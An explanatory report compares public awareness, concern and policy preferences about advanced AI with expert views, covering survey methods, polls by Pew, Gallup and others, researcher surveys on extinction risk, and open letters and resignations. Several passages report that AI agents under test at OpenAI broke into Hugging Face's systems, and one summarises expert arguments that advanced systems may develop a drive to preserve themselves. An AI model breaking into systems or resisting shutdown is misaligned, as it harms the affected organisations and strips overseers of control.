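# Public awareness of advanced AI and the demand for AI regulation

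## What would it mean for public awareness of AI to lag behind expert concern?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising images or programming. Advanced AI means the most capable current general-purpose systems and the more capable ones that people expect to follow. Many people who build or study these systems say that the public and governments pay far too little attention to them. Some warn of an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Opinion polls only partly support the complaint about inattention. By late 2026, most Americans said they were worried about AI and wanted stricter rules, but hardly any named AI when a pollster asked for the country's most important problem.

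Whether the public "lags" therefore depends on which of at least four things one measures. Awareness is having heard of something and knowing roughly what it is or can do. Concern is saying, when asked, that it is worrying or risky. Salience is how important the issue is to a person compared with other issues. Policy preference is what the person wants the government to do about it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and criticizes writers for often using "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, though the words refer to different things.

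Suppose a nurse in Ohio takes part in a poll. She first names rent as the most important problem facing the country. Asked next how concerned she is about AI, she says "very", thinking of her son's homework and a faked video of a politician. She has used a chatbot to write a cover letter but has never heard of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. She firmly agrees that the government should make companies test powerful AI systems before release. Her concern and support for regulation are high, but her awareness is low, and so is the salience of AI, since she named a different problem as the most important. A leaflet about agents might raise her awareness without changing that answer.

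Comparing experts on one of these measures with the public on another can easily create a false gap. A scientist who signs a warning about extinction and a voter who names rent as the most important issue could hold identical views about AI, because the signature expresses concern while the voter's answer shows salience.

"Lag" is also a claim about time, and there is little data to test it. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that most surveys on AI are single snapshots, and names two recurring YouGov polls among the few exceptions. A single snapshot can show that two groups differ, but not that one is trailing the other. Most studies also don't ask about advanced AI in particular. In the review by Biały and colleagues, the largest group of studies (39%) dealt with AI in general, and almost none of the empirical studies covered artificial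 general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work), so a respondent who says that "AI" worries her may be thinking of a face-recognition camera.

### Who counts as an expert

Authors of AI papers are the easiest experts to find. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies from 99,516 authors contacted in the summer of 2024, whose names came from an online repository of research papers. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center listed the speakers and authors at 21 conferences, found email addresses for 7,933 of them and received replies from 1,013, about one in eight. The conferences covered business, government and ethics as well as technical research, so a Pew "expert" may design neural networks or may study how banks use them. In Pew's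 *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*, the researcher Brian Kennedy says that the answers represent only the people who gave them. There is no census of AI experts that could be used to correct the sample.

Safety researchers have spent the longest studying how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, but many presumably entered the field because they were already worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, with 272 specialists in AI risk. It warns that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. It also notes that its specialists have no track record as forecasters, so their probabilities may be poorly calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance may not happen about one time in ten.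 Professional forecasters do have track records, but according to the study, generalists lack the knowledge to distinguish between 24 kinds of technical risk.

Company leaders see AI systems before anyone else does, but they could gain or lose money depending on what the public believes. This could bias them towards either overstating or understating the risks, since dire warnings make their products seem powerful but also encourage regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake, and complain that a few such voices dominate the debate.

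Survey results may depend heavily on who is asked. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, answering an adapted version of the question before the event, gave a median answer in the 40–60% range. Some of that tenfold difference must come from changes in the wording and answer format, and from the two years between the surveys, but people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are also not a representative sample.

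Survey results depend on the question as much as on the group asked. O'Donovan and colleagues asked their researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and classed only 3.4% of the replies as existential risk. They see this as a corrective to the "AI safety" field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. They also criticise surveys like Grace's, which they say treat researchers as having privileged access to the future and hide how uncertain they are. That is a fair criticism of the probability question, but the open question allows only one answer, so it measures which worry is foremost. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% but worries more about misinformation would be consistent with both surveys. The 3.4% also depends on the coding, since the team filed "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) under separate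 headings. Added together with existential risk, these come to 12% at most, because one reply could carry up to three codes. Worry about advanced systems, broadly defined, is a minority answer among these researchers, though less rare than 3.4% suggests.

### How pollsters measure opinion

Most of the evidence comes from surveys. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. Pew Research Center draws home addresses from the US Postal Service's file and invites one adult per household to join a standing panel. Random selection lets pollsters calculate a margin of error. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the true figure lies within that distance of the estimate in about 19 samples out of 20. With 1,000 respondents and a share of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points.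 Pew's survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024 had a margin of 1.6 points, a little more than the 1.3 the formula gives, because Pew oversampled some groups and then weighted the answers to match the population.

The margin of error covers only random sampling error, not errors caused by badly worded questions or by people not responding. The response rate for that survey was 3%, counting everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later dropped out.

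Opt-in panels consist of volunteers, often recruited through advertisements or reward sites, whose answers pollsters weight to resemble the population. They are less accurate on average than probability-based panels. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* put the same questions to six online samples in 2021 and checked the answers against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys and records. The average error was 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. For adults under 30, the opt-in error rose to about 11 points. But all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because people who agree to join a panel are unusually engaged in civic life. Such people probably also follow news about AI more closely, so even probability panels may overstate awareness somewhat.

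Much of the error in opt-in polls seems to come from "bogus respondents". Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* explains that people earn a small reward for each completed survey, which gives them an incentive to rush through as many as possible. These respondents tend to answer "yes" to everything, which distorts estimates most when the true share is small. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* reports that 20% of respondents under 30 in one opt-in poll called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew put the claim to a probability sample, 3% of young adults agreed. A surprisingly high opt-in figure for an extreme belief about AI among young people deserves the same suspicion. The survey firm SSRS, which has an interest in the matter because it runs a probability panel, warns in *How machine learning and a parallel probability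 sample can help* that AI-powered bots can now open false accounts and complete hundreds of surveys a day.

Survey results also depend on whether the question lists possible answers. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. When given five options, 58% chose the economy, but only 35% named it when given no list. According to Pew's guide to *questionnaire design* (2020), 43% of those who answered without a list gave a reply that was not among the five, against 8% of those who heard the options. Because a list reminds people of what is on it, more people will choose AI from a list than will think of it themselves, and the two results should never be presented side by side as if they measured the same thing. People also skip open questions more often, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions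 result in higher item nonresponse rates*.

Many polls on AI ask people whether they agree with a statement. The weakness of this format is acquiescence, which *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) describes as a tendency to agree with questions whatever their content. Some people who agree that "the government should regulate AI" would also have agreed with the opposite. One common remedy is to offer answers specific to the subject, as in "How much regulation should there be: none, a little, or a lot?"

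A forced-choice question makes people pick between stated alternatives, such as mandatory safety tests that delay new products and faster release without such tests. It tells respondents a drawback of the popular answer. But the pollster writes both alternatives, and a person who holds neither view must still choose.

In a conjoint experiment, each respondent picks between two invented policies shown side by side, then repeats this with several more pairs. Who enforces each policy, whether it requires outside audits, and how much it adds to prices all vary at random. If respondents pick policies with audits 56% of the time and policies without them 44% of the time, the audits themselves account for the 12-point difference, averaged over all the other features, because chance alone decided which policies had them. The method shows how people weigh one feature against another, which a simple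 question about support cannot. It does not show that a majority would vote for audits, since a minority with strong feelings can produce the same average, and respondents face no consequences for choosing between imaginary laws.

### Agenda-setting and framing

Explanations of public opinion on AI often draw on agenda-setting, an idea from communication research that the amount of news coverage an issue gets affects how important people consider it. McCombs and Shaw reported a first test of the idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They credited its most succinct statement to the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the two or three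 main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political content of the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The correlation between the emphasis issues received in major news items and the emphasis voters gave them was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

That number is weaker evidence than it looks. The tables list only five main issues, and the study compares voters as a group with the media as a group, so it cannot show that any particular person took a priority from the news. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove their hypothesis. They answered the suspicion that editors were following their readers by pointing out that five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others originated in Chapel Hill. Real events could still have influenced both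 the press and the public, and the same problem arises whenever coverage of AI and worry about AI rise together.

Framing is how a text presents an issue once it is in the news. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. By "salient" he means noticeable or memorable, which is broader than an issue's rank among other issues. A report on a new AI model can present it as part of a race with China, where the danger is falling behind and the remedy is fewer rules, or as an untested product, where the remedy is testing.

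Entman mainly illustrates framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one programme would "save" 200 of them for certain, 72% of subjects preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result, but 22% preferred the same programme when told that 400 would "die". Entman adds that frames do not work on everyone, because people also bring their own beliefs to a text. He also finds framing effects in polls. A majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the survey question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Mentioning innovation or children in a poll question about AI rules would also frame the issue.

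### A short timeline

The surveys by Pew and by O'Donovan and colleagues both date from 2024, after the first three of these events and before the last two.

- **November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot through which much of the public first used advanced AI.
- **March 2023:** An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
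- **May 2023:** Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **July 2026:** AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI later reported.
- **November 2026:** Americans elect a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate in the midterm elections on the 3rd.

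## Are AI experts more worried than the public?

The public is more worried than AI experts on most questions that pollsters have asked both groups. In one of the larger comparisons, Pew Research Center in 2024 surveyed 1,013 people who had spoken or published at AI conferences and a probability sample of 5,410 US adults.

| Pew's question | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
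| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
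| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that the government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public differ by nearly 40 points on AI's overall effect, but by only a few points or not at all on false information, bias and regulation. Experts who like AI do not necessarily want the government to leave it alone. Among experts, 76% expect to benefit personally and 56% fear that regulation will be too weak, so at least 32% hold both views. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about one occupation: 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, perhaps because experts follow self-driving vehicles more closely.

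The expert figures depend on who replied, because Pew did not weight them. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's 17%. Experts' views also varied by employer, with 60% of those at universities having little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

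None of the questions in the table mentions extinction or a loss of human control. A researcher who expects large benefits and also sees a 10% chance of disaster could truthfully answer "positive".

O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked the researchers they surveyed some questions that the UK's Office for National Statistics had put to the British public in 2023. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, against 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, against 36% of the public. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year later, though those based in the UK did not differ much from the rest.

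In a newer survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) questioned 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public in 2025, mostly in Europe. 83% of the public and 46% of the practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative, and 77% and 51% expected its future effect to be negative. Both groups appear far more pessimistic than Pew's, but Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people fill in each other's surveys. Nearly a third of the public group worked in technology. The percentages therefore cannot be taken to represent any country's population, although the public was more negative than the practitioners, as in Pew's results.

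The public can also be more cautious than researchers when both expect the same thing to happen. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI systems that could feel and perceive. In both groups, the median respondent thought there was a 50% chance that such a system would exist by 2050. But 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers, and 41% of the public thought developers should never build them, compared with 17% of the researchers. Opinions on this unusual topic may not carry over to chatbots or agents, but they suggest that the difference in worry does not come only from different expectations about the technology.

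### What researchers say about catastrophe

Many experts expect AI to do a lot of good but also think it could end very badly. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey in which Bao, Calice and Brossard grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

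Most of the evidence on researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four surveys, including the 2023 one, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought machines able to outperform people at every task would more likely lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. They made up about a third of all respondents, and most of them would presumably have counted as "positive" in Pew's survey.

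AI Impacts ran its newest survey wave in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading venues. About one in ten replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Respondents' median probability of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

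The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose only modestly from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can push the median straight from 5% to 10%. The doubling therefore doesn't mean that researchers became twice as worried.

The number is rough for other reasons too. Grace's team found in 2023 that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but this doesn't show whether the people who ignored the invitation worry less. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts drew on. The answers also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the date for a 50% chance was 2042. When it asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. A group whose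 answers to two such similar questions are 56 years apart does not have precise probabilities to report. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that critics underrate the method because of misunderstandings, which she partly blames on her own brief account of the 2022 survey. The survey still supports a less precise conclusion, that a large share of researchers who publish at the main conferences do not consider the risk negligible.

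Researchers agree more about safety research than about the speed of development. Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents in the 2024 wave wanted more or much more safety research. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. Opinion may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Showing that researchers had changed their minds would require asking the same question of the same kind of sample in both years.

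More researchers in the 2024 wave were troubled by misinformation and manipulation than by AI taking over. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% said the spread of false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. This fits the responses to O'Donovan and colleagues' open question, which rarely mentioned existential risk. The public's list of worries is similar.

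Little evidence suggests that the average researcher is more alarmed about extinction than the average American. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll in which 53% of 1,770 US adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. If "likely" means close to an even chance, that is far more pessimistic than the researchers' median estimate of 10%. But "somewhat likely" is vague, and YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel. People who chose that answer in a few seconds probably did not make the kind of forecast that AI Impacts asked for. The poll is therefore only weak evidence that the public fears extinction more than researchers do.

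### Why experts disagree

Individual experts' estimates of the existential risk from AI range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at the low end and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives 99%, at the high end. To find out why experts disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and received 111 replies.

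The answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that people control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster saw future AI as an agent that might be hard to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also called those risks overstated. Someone can think both that a danger deserves attention and that others exaggerate it.

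Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, but that is the share who claimed to know it at least fairly well.) Another was scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

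Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than a considered rejection of it, but his data only weakly support this. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample from an AI safety fellowship, and a small group that is both well-read and worried can produce much of such a correlation. He also randomly assigned participants to read either one of three short warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the warnings clearly changed opinions. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism,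 they should have had more effect, though reading for under five minutes is a weak test.

Sceptics would not necessarily drop their arguments if they read more. One argument is that present methods will not lead to human-level AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Several of Field's respondents objected to forecasts that extrapolate from past trends, since trends in technology often flatten. Another argument is that AI resembles earlier technologies, so the harm will come from the people and companies that use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this position "AI as normal technology". O'Donovan and colleagues lean towards it, and add, from the sociology of science, that the people closest to a technology tend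 to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed.

Different expectations about AGI seem to be one source of disagreement. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Only 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but that was still more than the 1% among other respondents.

All of these surveys predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One of Field's respondents had argued that language models have no agency and no objectives of their own, and the incident makes the simple form of that argument harder to defend. It does not refute the broader sceptical case, because systems can do unexpected damage without being close to permanently escaping human control. A new survey of the same researchers might show whether the incident changed their views.

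### Open letters and resignations

The impression that experts are more worried than everyone else comes largely from public warnings. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter proposing a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The institute wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. The signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

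The one-sentence statement of May 2023 asked for much less. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but proposed no measures. Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely, and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside people from outside the field, such as the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

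The warnings of 2026 came mostly from people who worked at AI companies or had recently left them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

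Hubinger's claim is much stronger than the median answer in AI Impacts' survey, though the figures look similar. He put the chance of extinction alone within a decade at more than 10%, while AI Impacts' general question has no deadline and also includes permanent disempowerment.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He also wanted independent outsiders to help evaluate AI models, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that development should slow down. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, reports an objection from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He said that the companies exaggerate how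 much the problem is one of coordination, and that each could simply stop on its own.

The shorter and vaguer an open letter is, the more people with different opinions can sign it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and wants only more research could have signed the statement of May 2023, and so could someone who puts it at 50% and wants a ban. Nobody knows how many experts read the statement and declined to sign, so even a thousand signatures cannot show what share of the field agrees. The letters did establish that the worry is not confined to outsiders or cranks.

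A resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a signature because the person gives up a job, but a sincere person can still be wrong. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hinton telling the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and adding that nobody knows how to estimate it. The second remark is a reason to put less weight on the first.

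Interviews can give a misleading picture of a whole workforce in the same way. SMARTmania describes a video series in which the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that mainly people with something to say agreed to take part, and that safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

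### Where experts are ahead of the public

Experts differ from the public most consistently in how fast they expect AI to improve. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and also questions the general public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with a strong record in forecasting. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%.

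In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 forecasts, experts expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours. The public expected this in 2037. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records but mostly no special knowledge of AI, gave the earliest date, 2028. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally said that experts gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, but the figure was a forecast of the panel's future opinions, not the probability of the scenario. After a critic pointed out the error, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert thought 23% of the panel would say the world most resembled that scenario.

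The institute also concluded in 2026 that its median expert substantially underestimates progress, judging by recent benchmark results. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have also moved their forecasts earlier. In 2016 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, and by 2024 they had moved that date to 2042. Most of the public has been even slower than experts to expect progress.

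Whether AI experts are more worried than the public depends on the kind of expert. AI researchers as a whole are more hopeful than the public, less worried about jobs and about equally supportive of regulation, but safety researchers differ from the rest. Field asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. At most about ten safety researchers took part, but the warnings of September 2026 came from the same kind of specialist. These specialists, along with some others at the leading companies, believe a catastrophe could come sooner than the public thinks, and they know the arguments for expecting one better than the public does.

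Experts can fairly be called ahead of the public in forecasting AI progress, because the people who expected more progress have so far been more accurate. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, so the specialists may be early or mistaken about that risk. The public seems to have become worried about AI without expecting it to advance nearly as fast as the experts do.

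## How much does the public know about advanced AI, and how worried is it?

Most Americans say they know something about AI, and about half say it makes them more concerned than excited. Pollsters have measured concern much better than knowledge. Pew has asked about concern since 2021, but most polls have people rate their own knowledge and rarely ask about the most capable systems.

### What people know

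Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) found no such rise. It asked people whether they felt they knew "a great deal, a good amount, just some, or hardly anything" about AI, and 47% chose one of the top two answers in April 2025, compared with 45% in March 2026. Gallup's figure is higher partly because someone who answers "just some" to Quinnipiac could fairly answer "somewhat knowledgeable" to Gallup.

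Use has grown faster than self-rated knowledge. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of a random sample of 1,397 adults in March 2026. In it, 51% said they had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier, and 27% had used it to analyse data, up from 17%. Younger adults are still more likely to have used AI. YouGov (2026) found in March that 73% of adults under 30 had done so, compared with 52% of those aged 65 and over. But all eight activities on Quinnipiac's list can be done with an ordinary chatbot, and someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice learns little about systems that work alone for hours.

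People may also misjudge what they know. In the same poll, 56% were confident they could tell a real video from an AI-generated fake. But 28% said they had shared a video and later found out it was AI-generated, and others have presumably done so without finding out.

The closest thing to a factual test concerns "hallucination", the tendency of AI systems to make things up. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 online survey in which 2,519 US adults responded to a series of statements, five of which have a clear right answer.

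| Statement | Right answer | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even when an AI gives a definitive answer, it might still be wrong | Agree | 74% | 5% | 20% |
| If AI is connected to the internet, it will never make things up | Disagree | 68% | 9% | 24% |
| AI may give you a wrong answer when you ask it a fact | Agree | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth | Disagree | 51% | 18% | 31% |
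| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way | Disagree | 49% | 15% | 36% |

Most people know that AI makes mistakes, but only about half reject the idea that careful use prevents them. Few people gave wrong answers. Those who were neither right nor wrong mostly chose "neither agree nor disagree", which probably means they didn't know. Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which may inflate the share of correct answers on the two statements where "agree" is correct.

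These questions test whether people know about AI's faults rather than its capabilities. On a survey item more relevant to advanced AI, 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without either company knowing at first. People had given those agents a task, so the survey statement is too vague to call simply wrong, but anyone reassured by it would have been surprised.

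Pollsters also ask for opinions about AI's capabilities. In 2026, Americans still rated AI as worse than people at every task Gallup had also asked about in 2023, including driving and giving medical advice, although the share saying so about driving had fallen by seven points. Early in 2026, 19% told YouGov that some technology was already more intelligent than people, and another 46% thought this was likely to happen eventually. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This fits the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the public expects slower progress than experts do.

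In September 2026, 69% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This shows awareness of the warnings, but people can follow such a story without learning what an AI agent is.

### How worry has changed

Pew Research Center has the longest survey series on worry about AI. It asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel, overall, "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". The latest wave, from 22 to 28 June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age.

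| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

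Nearly all of the rise from 37% to 52% happened between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after the release of ChatGPT. Pew's 2021 question was longer and described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks. The result moved by only one point when Pew switched to the present wording in 2022, so the change in wording can't explain the later jump.

Overall concern has barely changed since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The oldest group was 19 points more concerned than the youngest in 2023, but only four points more in 2026.

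Worry may still be growing even though answers to this question have stayed flat. Pew asks whether people feel more concern or more excitement, not how strongly they feel either, so a person who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and is frightened now gives the same answer both times. The 37% who feel both equally are also concerned to some degree. When Quinnipiac asked about concern alone in March 2026, 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned.

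Public opinion about AI's harms has worsened recently. In Gallup's series, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. As Gallup notes, this reversed two years of improving attitudes, but it only returned the figure to about its 2023 level. After two years of gradual gains, the share who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly also fell, from 31% to 27%, though it remained above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

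Quinnipiac found a larger shift. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%, so most of the net change came from people forming an opinion.

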